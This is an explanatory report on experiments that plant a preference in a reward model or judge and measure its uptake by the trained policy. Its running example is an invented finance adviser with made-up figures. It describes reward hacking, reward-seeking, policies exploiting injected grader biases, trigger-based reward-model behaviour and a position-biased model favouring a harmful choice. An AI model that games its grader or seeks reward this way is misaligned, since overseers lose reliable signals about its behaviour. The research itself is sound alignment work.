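# How to measure whether a preference planted in a reward model transfers to the model it trains

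## What the experiment asks, and the training methods it relies on

Developers train a language model in stages. It first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, then to follow instructions from worked examples. In a later stage the model, now called the policy, writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The graders considered here are also models, and they may favour long answers, confident ones, or ones that agree with the user, without anyone having intended it. The experiment tests whether such a preference ends up in the policy, and in what form.

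To measure whether a preference transfers, researchers give a grader a preference of their own choosing (a planted preference), train a policy against that grader, and compare the result with a control run that is identical except that the preference is absent, reversed or replaced. The uptake is the change in behaviour that remains after this comparison. Many people assume that preferences do transfer, and *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of training on scores that language models give against a list of criteria, states flatly that the resulting policies inherit their judges' biases. That is a reasonable guess, but it leaves open how much of the preference transfers and whether the policy ends up with the same preference or only something that resembles it in training.

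This report uses an invented experiment with made-up figures as its running example. A judge scores a policy's answers to questions about personal finance, and the experimenters make the judge favour the cautious option, such as paying off a loan before investing or keeping savings in an insured account. Before training, the policy recommends the cautious option in 30% of its answers, which is its base rate.

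### Two kinds of grader

A reward model is a language model with a small extra output layer that returns one number for a prompt and an answer. It learns from comparisons: two answers to the same prompt, and a label for the one that a person or another model preferred. The usual training rule comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in textbook form. Answer A beats answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning. Training then minimises

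loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

averaged over the comparisons, which pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the rejected one's. Only the difference enters. Adding ten points to every answer to the same prompt changes nothing, so a planted preference exists only as a gap between answers to one prompt.

A judge needs no such training. It is an ordinary language model that is told to score answers by a prompt or rubric, or whose score the experimenters read from the probabilities it assigns. Lambert reproduces a well-known judge prompt that tells the model to ignore the length and order of the answers, because judges tend to be influenced by both.

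### How scores and comparisons become behaviour

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes an answer, the grader scores it, and a second network (the value function) estimates what score to expect at each point in the text. The update makes words more probable when they led to a better result than estimated, and less probable when they led to a worse one. PPO also clips its updates, so once a word's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the rewarded direction, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective. This keeps any one batch of scores from changing the policy too much.

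Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, works without a value function. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's score is standardised by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method and used groups of 64. Standardising matters for a planted preference because it can remove the effect of the bonus's size. Suppose the invented adviser writes ten answers of equal quality, three of them cautious, and the judge adds one point for caution. After standardising, each cautious answer scores +1.53 and each of the others −0.65. A bonus of a tenth of a point would give exactly the same standardised scores, because nothing else separates the ten answers. In practice answers also differ in quality, and those differences can outweigh a small bonus.

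The base rate of cautious answers also matters, because the policy learns nothing about caution from a group that has none. With ten answers per group and a base rate of 30%, about 3 groups in 100 have no cautious answers, but at a base rate of 1% about 90 would.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons and uses no scores during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy itself, with β·log(p(y)/p₀(y)) in place of the score. Here p(y) is the policy's current probability for answer y, p₀(y) is its starting probability, and β is a constant that sets how closely the policy stays to its starting point. Each step raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's, and the update is strongest where the policy has the pair in the wrong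 order. If a grader labels the comparisons, a planted preference enters the training data through the grader's choice of winners.

Best-of-N selection is simpler still. Developers draw N answers from the model, score them with the grader and keep the top one. As Lambert stresses, this leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the preference can transfer to the policy only if the developers then fine-tune the model on the winning answers, a method known as rejection sampling. Best-of-N is still a quick way to preview how a grader's preference affects which answers are selected. If the invented judge always ranked a cautious answer first, and each draw had a 30% chance of being cautious, the best of four would be cautious 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴) without any training.

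A larger N increases both the reward and the drift from the starting model. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes a case in which the usual formula for this drift, log N − (N − 1)/N, differs from the true value by an unbounded amount. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) note in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that the effectiveness of best-of-N depends critically on the quality of the reward model.

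### What the KL penalty implies for an added preference

Training with PPO or GRPO often includes a term that holds the policy near its starting point. For a given prompt, the policy then maximises

average score − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

where the KL divergence is the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when nothing has changed and grows as the policy drifts. The constant β sets the price of drift. This objective has an exact optimum, which Rafailov and colleagues use as the starting point for DPO:

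p(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, rearrange the objective: it equals β·log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and this distribution, so it is largest when that divergence is zero.

Suppose the grader adds b points to any answer that shows the planted preference. At the optimum, this bonus multiplies the odds of such an answer by exp(b/β), compared with the optimum for the same grader without the bonus. The grader's other rewards cancel out of that ratio. If 30% of answers to some question showed the preference for the invented adviser without the bonus, a bonus equal to β would raise that share to about 54%. In real runs, the relationship between a preference's strength and its uptake is more complicated.

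The reward changes the probabilities of answers the policy could already give, so an answer that starts at zero probability stays there however highly the grader scores it. The size of the scores matters as well as their order. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c, so two graders that rank every pair of answers the same way can still produce different policies. Checking which answer a grader prefers is therefore not enough to predict what a policy will learn from it.

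Real runs may stop well short of the optimum the formula describes, and the formula no longer applies when the KL penalty is switched off, which Lambert reports is the case in many recent runs for training reasoning. A more important limit here is that the formula applies to each prompt separately, so scores on finance questions determine the best policy only for finance questions. If the adviser also gives more cautious advice about mountain hikes, that is because the same weights produce all its answers. No term in the objective predicts how far the change will spread, so experimenters have to measure it.

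### The causal chain, and where it can break

For a preference to transfer from the reward model to the policy, experimenters must first plant it in the reward model. The preference must then change the scores the reward model gives the policy's own answers, since one that shows up only on specially written test pairs will have no effect. The changed scores must produce different updates, and those updates must change the policy's behaviour in situations that training did not include.

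*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) shows how the judge's scores change the policy in a single GRPO update. To a first approximation, the policy moves towards the preference by an amount that depends on the covariance between the judge's standardised score for each answer and how much that answer's probability would rise if the policy leaned further towards the preference. The policy can therefore move towards the preference even if no answer mentions it, as long as the answers that score above average tend to be the ones that a policy with that preference would be more likely to write.

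A preference can be strong in a reward model but weak in the policy it trains. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) reports an experiment with a reward model that had learned to favour a marked kind of response when a trigger document was present. The resulting gap in reward was 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another, against roughly zero for a reward model trained without the document context. In the trained policy, the corresponding signal was only about 0.08 and 0.12, or 17–23% of the gap in the reward model. That percentage probably varies with the scale of the rewards and the strength of the KL penalty, but the drop shows that testing the reward model cannot replace measuring the policy.

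A planted preference sometimes fails to transfer to the trained model. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) injected one known bias at a time into a judge, across two training datasets, and compared the results with runs that had no injected bias. On both datasets, policies learned to exploit a bias towards certain wording and a bias towards answers that praise themselves. They did not exploit a bias about tone on one dataset, or a bias about format on the other.

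### Why plant a preference at all

Graders already have many biases, but nobody knows exactly what they are, so the experiment adds a known one. For example, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that raters who work under sustained stress may come to prefer different answers, and that this shift could pass through the reward model into the policy. They present this as a hypothesis with an audit plan and have not run a training experiment. The datasets seldom record anything about a rater's state, so even if a policy did show the predicted style, many other causes could explain it.

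Natural biases are also correlated with quality and with one another. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length in a GRPO run, the answers got shorter, as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Carefully pairing runs only partly helps. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes pairs of GRPO runs that share a starting model, prompts, KL penalty and schedule, and differ only in the reward model's final scoring layer. Any difference between the two policies must come from the reward model or from chance, but it is harder to tell which of the reward model's biases caused it, because editing one natural bias may disturb others.

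Experimenters who plant a preference know what it is, which way it points and when it entered the grader, and they can build a second grader that holds the opposite preference. Suppose the two invented finance judges differ only over caution, and the probes (questions used only to measure the policy) show a difference in the length of the policy's answers. Then either caution affects answer length or the probes are picking up noise, and the experimenters can check which. With a natural bias, they would not know that anything needed checking. However, a planted preference is likely to be cleaner than a natural one, and often stronger, so its rate of uptake may not carry over to natural preferences.

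### Three outcomes that look alike in training

Suppose the training works, and the invented adviser now recommends caution in 70% of its answers to finance questions. It may have learned only a narrow habit, such as recommending the savings account whenever a question mentions one. Or it may have learned a disposition, a tendency that shows across many situations, including ones that were not rewarded in training. In that case, its advice about careers and surgery would become more cautious too.

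The trained model may also have learned something about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has an internal representation of its grader and its beliefs about what earns reward guide its behavior. A reward-seeking adviser recommends caution because it believes the grader favors caution, and would recommend bolder choices if it came to believe the grader now favored those.

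As long as the grader keeps rewarding caution, all three advisers can earn the same score, so training gives no reason to favour one over another. Højmark and colleagues compare this to an older case in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, which earned the same reward during training.

A habit can spread beyond the training task without being a disposition. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), models trained on mathematics questions learned to favour whichever answer was in position A, and several did the same on general-knowledge questions that were not part of the training. On one further prompt, a choice between a harmful option and honest work, an affected model seemed to favour harm. Swapping the two options changed its rate of harmful choices by roughly 84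 percentage points, while the control models' rates stayed flat. This is a single prompt, but it is fairly clear that the widespread habit was still a response to the position of the options and not to what they said.

Reward-seeking can spread as well. At Anthropic, Marks, Rivoire, Jermyn and colleagues (2025) taught a model about a set of exploitable errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model then showed whatever behaviour it believed reward models rate highly, including behaviour that the training had never reinforced. The invented adviser could likewise become cautious about surgery because it expects graders to like caution, even if it has no preference for caution itself. To distinguish reward-seeking from a planted preference, one has to change what the model believes about its grader. Reward-seeking may also vary by setting. Højmark and colleagues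 treat it as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, so a model might reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training and rely on simpler rules of thumb in ordinary chat.

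## Choosing a preference, building it into the grader and checking the result

A preference for cautious financial advice is a reasonable one to plant because the experimenters can recognise and reverse it, and the policy already shows it some of the time. Many other preferences lack one of these properties, and experimenters may discover this only after an expensive run.

### What makes a preference usable

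The base rate should be well away from both 0 and 1. A GRPO group gives no training signal about caution when all of its answers are cautious or none are. Such groups are as common at a base rate of 98% as at 2%, and at 98% the policy also has little room to become more cautious.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, two biases did not transfer, one for wishing the reader well in instruction-following tasks and one for a favoured layout in medical answers. The researchers suggest the likely reason is that the policy produced these features too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them, but they did not test this with longer runs. When they prompted the policy's starting model to produce each favoured feature, it produced the favoured words in every trial but the favoured layout in only 66%. On the dataset where the layout bias did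 transfer, the policy learned it much more slowly than the other biases, so it seems worth prompting the policy for a feature before training on it.

The experimenters also need a cheap way to check many thousands of answers for the feature. Suppose a detector misses 10% of cautious answers and wrongly flags 10% of the others. A true rise from 30% to 70% would appear as a rise from 34% to 66%, which is tolerable. Errors that the policy can exploit are worse. If the same detector awards the bonus and measures the outcome, the experimenters could mistake a policy that has only learned to add the word "prudent" for one that has become cautious. Two detectors that work differently, such as a word search and a language model, make this mistake easier to catch.

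Ideally, the feature is unrelated to answer quality. *Alignment Tampering* demonstrates that training can amplify a feature that tends to accompany better answers even when the grader judges only on quality, because a comparison records only which answer won. The experiments with injected judge biases measured this association with an odds ratio, which is the odds of the feature appearing in successful answers divided by the odds of it appearing in unsuccessful ones. A value of 1 means no association. Over the first 60 training steps, before any policy had begun to exploit its judge, the ratios ranged from 0.53 for self-praise to 1.09 for favoured words. Policies tended to take longer to exploit biases with lower ratios.

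Experimenters can do the same calculation on answers sampled before training. Suppose 80 of 200 good answers from the invented adviser are cautious, compared with 40 of 200 poor ones. The odds ratio is (80/120) ÷ (40/160), or about 2.7, so any grader that rewards good advice would also push the policy towards caution. The experimenters could then drop questions where caution is plainly right, such as whether to borrow money to bet on a single share, and keep those where sensible people differ.

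Finally, the preference needs a natural opposite for the control run. The opposite of caution is boldness, and Kim and Choi pair a judge that prefers one animal with a judge that prefers another. A preference for the word "prudent" has no obvious opposite except the word's absence. Even with caution, some answers are neither cautious nor bold, so penalizing cautious answers is different from rewarding bold ones. For example, an adviser who tells everyone to consult a professional would escape the penalty but earn no bonus.

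### Five ways to plant it

The most controllable method is to add a fixed bonus to an ordinary judge's score whenever a second judge detects the feature, as in the experiments with injected biases. The experimenters then know exactly how much reward the feature adds. They can also log the score and the bonus separately to see whether the quality score falls while the total keeps rising. The method is less realistic, though, because a real grader's preference is rarely all-or-nothing and tends to vary with the question.

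The "clean" part of such a score is clean only in that nobody has added the planted bias to it. To check its reliability, two of the researchers scored outputs from 24 sampled training steps using the clean judge's rubrics. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even an error that small could still correlate with the planted feature.

Experimenters who want many preferences at once can use a simulated reward model, which is a language model that checks each answer against a list of features and gives credit for each one it finds. In work at Anthropic, Marks, Rivoire, Jermyn and colleagues used 52 fictional biases. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) use a similar method to penalise unwanted behaviours. Their judge checks for all the listed behaviours in one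 pass and subtracts half a point for each one it finds. Errors add up as the list grows. With 50 features and a 2% rate of false alarms on each, an answer with none of them would still collect about one undeserved credit on average.

Biased labels are closer to how real reward models acquire their leanings. The experimenters alter the comparisons that the reward model learns from, so that answers with the feature win more often. If two answers differ only in the feature, and the one that has it wins a share q of the time, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the feature adds

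log(q / (1 − q))

points to the score. A cautious answer that wins 90% of such comparisons should therefore earn a lead of about 2.2 points. If it always wins, there is no best value. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and the strength of the preference depends on when training stops.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used labels for the opposite purpose, to remove biases from reward models. They took comparisons in which neither answer showed a given bias, had a language model rewrite the losing answer to show it, and kept that answer as the loser. To plant a preference for caution, one could write a cautious version of an existing answer and label it the winner over the original. Rewriting the losing answer and labeling it the winner over the answer that beat it would be a mistake, because the reward model would also learn to reward worse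 answers.

The share of labels that favour a feature is a poor guide to how strongly the reward model will prefer it. In a sample of the training data for four widely used reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two answers used a list format, that answer won 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. Yet on test pairs built to isolate each of five features, the average correlation between a feature and the preferred answer was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. The reward models may have turned small imbalances into large preferences. Relabelling can also overcorrect. Their corrective training cut the reward model's average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, but raised it from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting.

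The easiest way to give a judge a preference is to state it in the system prompt, where experimenters can change it by editing a sentence. However, the words of the prompt may have effects beyond the preference they state. Kim and Choi used a prompt that named an animal for a judge that scored lists of numbers. When they changed "love" to "hate" in the prompt, the judge's preferences among those lists stayed largely the same. Most of the effect came from the animal's name being in the prompt. A finance judge told to value caution may also be responding partly to the word "caution". An opposing prompt that uses the same words and swaps only which option it favours would help to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the stated preference.

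Fine-tuning puts the preference into the judge's weights, which is more realistic than a prompt but slower to adjust and more likely to change something else about the judge. Testing a fine-tuned judge on new comparisons can also easily overstate how strongly it applies the preference to the policy's outputs. Kim and Choi fine-tuned some judges on comparisons that named both animals in the same words, with only the preference reversed. These judges showed the preference on comparisons they had not seen, but in their scores for the policy's outputs it was only a quarter to two fifths as strong as in the original judges' scores.

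The bonus is probably the best choice for a first experiment, because if the policy doesn't learn the preference, the experimenters at least know that the reward contained it. Labels suit a later experiment on whether a preference could transfer in an ordinary training pipeline.

### Checking the grader with counterfactual pairs

However experimenters build in the preference, they then need to confirm that the grader has it. They usually do this by comparing its scores on counterfactual pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the feature being tested. Comparing its scores for cautious and bold answers in general would not isolate the preference, because those answers also differ in length, tone and accuracy.

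A language model can write these pairs, but it also leaves its own style in the text. If it polishes the prose while adding caution, the grader may be rewarding the polish. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore follow a protocol in which the model rewrites a response to add the feature, then rewrites the result to remove it. The test compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original, so both texts carry the model's style. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, ask for minimal edits instead and use three rewriting models from different companies. An effect that appears with all three is less likely to come from one model's style.

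For each pair i, let Δᵢ be the score of the version with the feature minus the score of the version without it. Bharadwaj and colleagues compute two measures over N pairs:

skew = (1/N) Σ 1[Δᵢ > 0]

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |1[Δᵢ > 0] − 1[people prefer the version with the feature]|

The expression 1[...] equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Skew is thus the share of pairs in which the grader prefers the feature, and miscalibration is the share in which it disagrees with the majority of three human raters. Skew does not determine miscalibration. If the grader and the rater majority each favour the feature in 60% of pairs, they may agree on every pair or disagree on as many as 80% of them.

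The study covered length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 prompts for each. It tested four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges. The reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%. The preference for structure is less worrying, because people liked the structured versions too, and miscalibration (how often the models disagreed with people) was only about 15%. For vagueness and jargon, miscalibration was above 50%, which is worse than chance. The language-model judges chose sycophantic versions roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

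The effect of planting a preference is the difference in skew between the grader with the preference and the same grader without it. If the hypothetical finance judge picked the cautious version in 61% of pairs before planting and 88% after, planting added 27 percentage points.

Skew ignores the size of the score differences, though, and training depends on that size, so a judge with a skew of 95% could still transfer the preference only weakly. Wang and colleagues instead use the average of Δᵢ, which they call bias strength. The experimenters should compare this average with how much scores ordinarily vary among answers to one prompt. If caution adds 0.3 points and the scores within a group have a standard deviation of 1.5, caution is worth a fifth of a standard deviation, and differences in quality will often outweigh it.

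The pairs should also come from the prompts that training will use. Wang and colleagues found that a leading reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, strongly preferred lists when users asked for how-to guides but showed no such preference across a broad mixture of prompts.

### Biases that strong reward models already have

However carefully a preference is planted, the reward model will already have others. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured five kinds of bias in five reward models. Three of the models were from the Skywork family, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 benchmark, and one was from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, a smaller type of language model.

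Their test for length used school mathematics problems, where an answer can be padded without becoming wrong. For each problem they compared an incorrect answer with a short correct one, averaging 171 words, and with a padded correct one, averaging 477. The DeBERTa model chose the short correct answer over the incorrect one about as often as chance, but it usually chose the padded correct answer over the incorrect one. Several of the newer models did the opposite, choosing the incorrect answer more often when the correct one was padded. The developers of these models had curated the training data to remove a bias toward length, and seem to have overcorrected.

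All five models penalised expressions of uncertainty. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began by admitting that the speaker was not entirely sure, and they scored a blunt wrong answer higher than a hesitant wrong one. In the finance example, cautious advice often comes in hesitant language, so a reward model might add a point for the cautious recommendation and subtract part of it for the phrasing. The experimenters would then see a weak preference and could wrongly conclude that planting had failed.

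The models also favoured certain positions in a list of options, with deviations of 2% to 28%. To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model got right on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models sided with the user in about 24% to 63% of cases. Scores also correlated weakly with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models. These correlations averaged about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction for individual models. A policy that writes in a favoured style would start with an advantage.

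Some of these biases are easier to remove than others. Fein and colleagues took the reward model's average internal activations for responses with a feature, subtracted the average for responses without it, and removed the resulting direction from the activations before the model computed its score. This reduced the biases about length, uncertainty and position, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by no more than 0.8 points. It did not work for writing style or for sycophancy, where reducing agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with users who were right. A planted preference that overlaps with agreeableness would probably be hard to isolate for the same reason.

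### Values inherited from the base model

Training a fresh reward model on balanced data may not avoid this. A reward model normally starts out as a language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that it keeps some of that model's values.

The researchers' method, exhaustive token search, has a reward model score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then looked up the rankings of two groups of words from a dictionary that psychologists had validated. Agency words concern individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", and communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "family". They tested ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, with 54 versions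 of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing, as it should if the rankings reflect values and not just familiarity with the words. The groups differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), which is a medium-sized effect. The difference is relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, 3.67 to 2.33 on average. The Gemma-based models had 5 communion words and no agency words.

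The same split appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models assign to these words, before any reward training. To compare two language models directly, Christian and colleagues needed a measure that would not be swamped by junk tokens that neither model would ever write. They chose one by planting a value. They fine-tuned a Gemma model to favour ten words associated with authority, then checked which of several candidate measures best recovered those words. The winner was

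½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p and q are the two models' probabilities for a token. By this measure, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons from a Gemma model to a Llama model, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from one Llama and one Gemma model, with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first few thousand steps, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. Across runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data shrank the final gap, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. This is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only two dimensions of value and one pair of base models. When they added reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen, the gap to the other two did not close even after 100,000 comparisons. Another research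 group's pair of reward models, trained with a method designed to preserve more of the base model, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000.

These measurements cover scores for single words, so they don't show how much of the difference would reach a policy, but they do show that a grader without a planted preference is not neutral. Suppose the unmodified finance judge already scores cautious answers 0.3 points higher. Adding a point for caution gives cautious answers a lead of 1.3, while adding a point for boldness gives bold answers a lead of only 0.7. Two equally strong planted preferences would then push the policy by different amounts, and even the unmodified judge would make it more cautious. For the same reason, the grader with the planted preference and its control should share a base model. If one started from Llama and the other from Gemma, the policies might differ in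 how much they favor freedom or love, as well as in how cautious they are about money.

### Searching for preferences nobody planted

Counterfactual pairs can test only for features that someone has thought of. Planting one preference may also introduce preferences that no one thought to test for. For example, if the cautious answers in the training data were also more formal, the reward model may learn to prefer formality. Wang and colleagues use language models to look for such preferences automatically.

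Their search starts by scoring responses from several open models with the reward model. A language model reads the responses to each prompt with their scores and proposes features that seem more common in the high-scoring ones. The rewriting models then build counterfactual pairs for each proposed feature. The search keeps the features that the reward model favors most and an independent judge favors least, generates variations on them, and repeats the process. Finally, it tests the remaining features on new prompts.

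The search, run on Skywork-V2-8B over 20 topics, produced 17 candidate biases, of which 10 held up statistically on unseen prompts. The oddest was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about politics, which the search found by luck. A typing error in one sampled response led to the proposal that the model rewarded spelling mistakes, and then that it rewarded doubled words. Both were wrong, and the next proposal was extra spaces.

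A search result may describe only part of a wider bias. In answers about made-up events, the search found that the reward model favored quotations attributed to named officials. Wang and colleagues then tested a broader description, invented but plausible details of any kind. The reward model scored answers with such details 2.52 points higher on average, while the independent judge preferred them in only about 16% of comparisons.

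The method suits planting experiments because, as Wang and colleagues point out, it can compare any two models. The experimenters could replace the reward model with the planted grader and the judge with the unmodified grader. The search would then look for whatever the planting had changed. Caution should appear near the top of the resulting list, and anything else on it is a side effect to fix or at least measure.

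Wang and colleagues tested the first step of such a search by adding random noise to a reward model, along with known bonuses for features such as opening with "Sure" or using bulleted lists. The language model could often name the right feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. Detection depended more on how many of the sampled responses had the feature. It worked best when there were plenty of responses both with and without the feature, and worse when the feature was very rare or nearly universal. They ran only ten trials per condition, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, such a search could easily miss a preference for something that the sampled models hardly ever write.

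### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the question

All the checks so far score responses collected or written before training. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no check of this kind can establish what a policy will learn. Their theorem is about removing a bias from a reward model, but planting a preference is the same kind of edit in reverse.

They construct four starting policies while holding fixed the test set, the reward model before and after the edit, and the true quality of every response. Any score computed from the test set is the same in all four cases because it does not depend on the starting policy. Yet training leads to four different outcomes. In the first, the edit works as intended. In the second, quality improves but an unrelated feature also shifts. In the third, a new bias replaces the old one and quality does not improve. In the fourth, the edit overcorrects and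 quality falls.

The finance example shows how this can happen. Suppose two starting policies both recommend caution in 30% of answers. The first always writes 150 words. The second writes 250 words when it recommends caution and 150 otherwise, so its answers average 180. Suppose we then train both against a grader that rewards only caution, with a bonus equal to β. At the optimum, each policy recommends caution about 54% of the time. The first still averages 150 words, but the second averages about 204. The grader has no preference about length, so no test of it could have revealed this difference, which arises because the second policy writes longer answers when it recommends caution.

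The length-penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues shows how large the side effects can be. Going from no penalty to the strongest one shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, but it also raised expressed confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered accuracy on open-ended trivia questions from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a researcher who had looked only at length and multiple-choice scores would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy.

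Lamparth and colleagues propose scoring the outputs of the trained policies too. They prove that the four outcomes are always distinguishable given the true quality of those outputs and how far each unrelated feature has moved. This is close to true by definition, since those quantities define the outcomes, but it is a guide to what to measure. They surveyed 30 published methods for removing bias and found none for which all of these measurements had been reported. They recommend optimising against the edited reward model with best-of-N or a short training run, from at least two starting policies of different origins. At a minimum, researchers should track length, expressed confidence and sycophancy. They should also report the overall scale of the scores before and after the edit, because planting or removing a preference can change that scale and so unintentionally weaken or strengthen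 the KL penalty.

Of the two, best-of-N takes less compute, but it can only select among answers that the starting policy already gives. Baldo and colleagues trained a policy for 200 steps to reply as a counsellor, using a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. The share of its replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. A second policy, trained to write short stories on varied prompts, ended up using the word "galactic" in nearly every story. Best-of-N would probably have missed both features because they were so rare in the starting policy's answers.

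Baldo and colleagues found these habits by searching the policy's outputs during training. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent responses, each labelled as scoring above or below its group's average on the reward model. It looked for suspicious patterns in the responses that training was about to reinforce, and a pattern counted only if it appeared on at least two prompts. In the counselling run, this search found 20 behaviours. Without penalties for them, over 90% of the final policy's replies showed at least one. The reward model's score kept rising in training, but the policy's score on an outside benchmark of counselling skill fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37.

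In a planting experiment, the researchers would want to run the search without the penalties, because penalties that differ between the planted run and its control would add a second difference between them. They also need to repeat the search on fresh outputs in every run, including the controls, because finding the unwanted preferences once and repairing the grader is not enough. When Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the behaviours they had discovered, policies trained against the new version still learned to exploit it.

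## Control runs, and how many are needed

Suppose the planted judge passes its checks, and training against it raises the invented adviser's share of cautious answers from 30% to 58%. Some of that rise might have happened with any judge. To find out how much, the experimenters train two more policies from the same starting point. The first trains against the same judge without the planted preference and ends at 38%. The second trains against a judge that prefers bold options and ends at 21%.

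### Three differences and what they estimate

The raw change is 58 − 30 = 28 points. Comparing the trained policy with the untrained one removes the caution the policy showed before training. The 28 points therefore reflect everything that happened in training, and the planted preference is only one part of that.

The neutral run measures how much of the change comes from causes other than the planted preference. Its policy became 8 points more cautious although nobody had set out to reward caution. Perhaps good answers to these questions tend to be cautious, or the judge inherited a slight leaning toward caution from its base model, or any training at all makes this policy more cautious. The experimenters don't need to know which, because the planted run shares all of these causes. Subtracting the neutral run's score from the planted run's gives 58 − 38 = 20 points, which is the most direct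 estimate of uptake, the effect of adding this preference to this judge.

Half the difference between the planted and opposite runs is (58 − 21)/2 = 18.5 points. This is the average of the 20 points that a preference for caution added and the 17 that a preference for boldness took away. Comparing these two runs cancels effects that both planted judges have and the neutral one lacks. For instance, both planted judges may reward answers that commit to a recommendation over answers that tell the reader to consult a professional. Both policies would then become more decisive, and someone who compared only the planted and neutral runs would wrongly conclude that a preference for caution makes a policy decisive.

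The two preferences had nearly equal effects when measured in odds, so the gap between 20 and 17 need not mean that caution is easier to teach than boldness. Compared with the neutral judge, the planted judge multiplied the odds of a cautious answer by 2.25, and the opposite judge divided them by 2.31. Odds are a suitable measure because a bonus multiplies them at the optimum of the training objective. The gap can appear in percentages because multiplying the odds by a given factor changes a percentage more when the percentage is close to 50%.

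The half-difference doesn't show how much of the gap each judge caused. If the neutral run had also ended at 58%, half the difference would still be 18.5 points, even though the preference for caution had added nothing. It therefore seems worth training at least a few neutral policies, even when the main comparison is between opposite preferences.

### How far a policy moves without any preference to learn

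There are several ways to make the reward neutral. The obvious choice is to use the unmodified judge, which still rewards quality. Kim and Choi also averaged the scores of two judges with opposing preferences, which keeps whatever the two judges have in common. A third option is a reward that carries no information about the answer, such as the random reward in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which gives each answer 1 or 0 with equal probability. Giving every answer the same score would not work as a control for GRPO, which learns only from score differences within a group of answers.

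Training on random rewards can change a policy substantially. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes a well-known case in which random rewards raised the score of a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on a standard test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards that tracked correct answers. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little under random rewards or got worse. Researchers disagree about the reason. Proposed explanations include a side effect of clipping that amplifies habits the model already has, and the possibility that the model had seen the test in its earlier training. Because drift depends heavily on the starting model, experimenters who plant a preference can't rely on a neutral run from someone else's policy.

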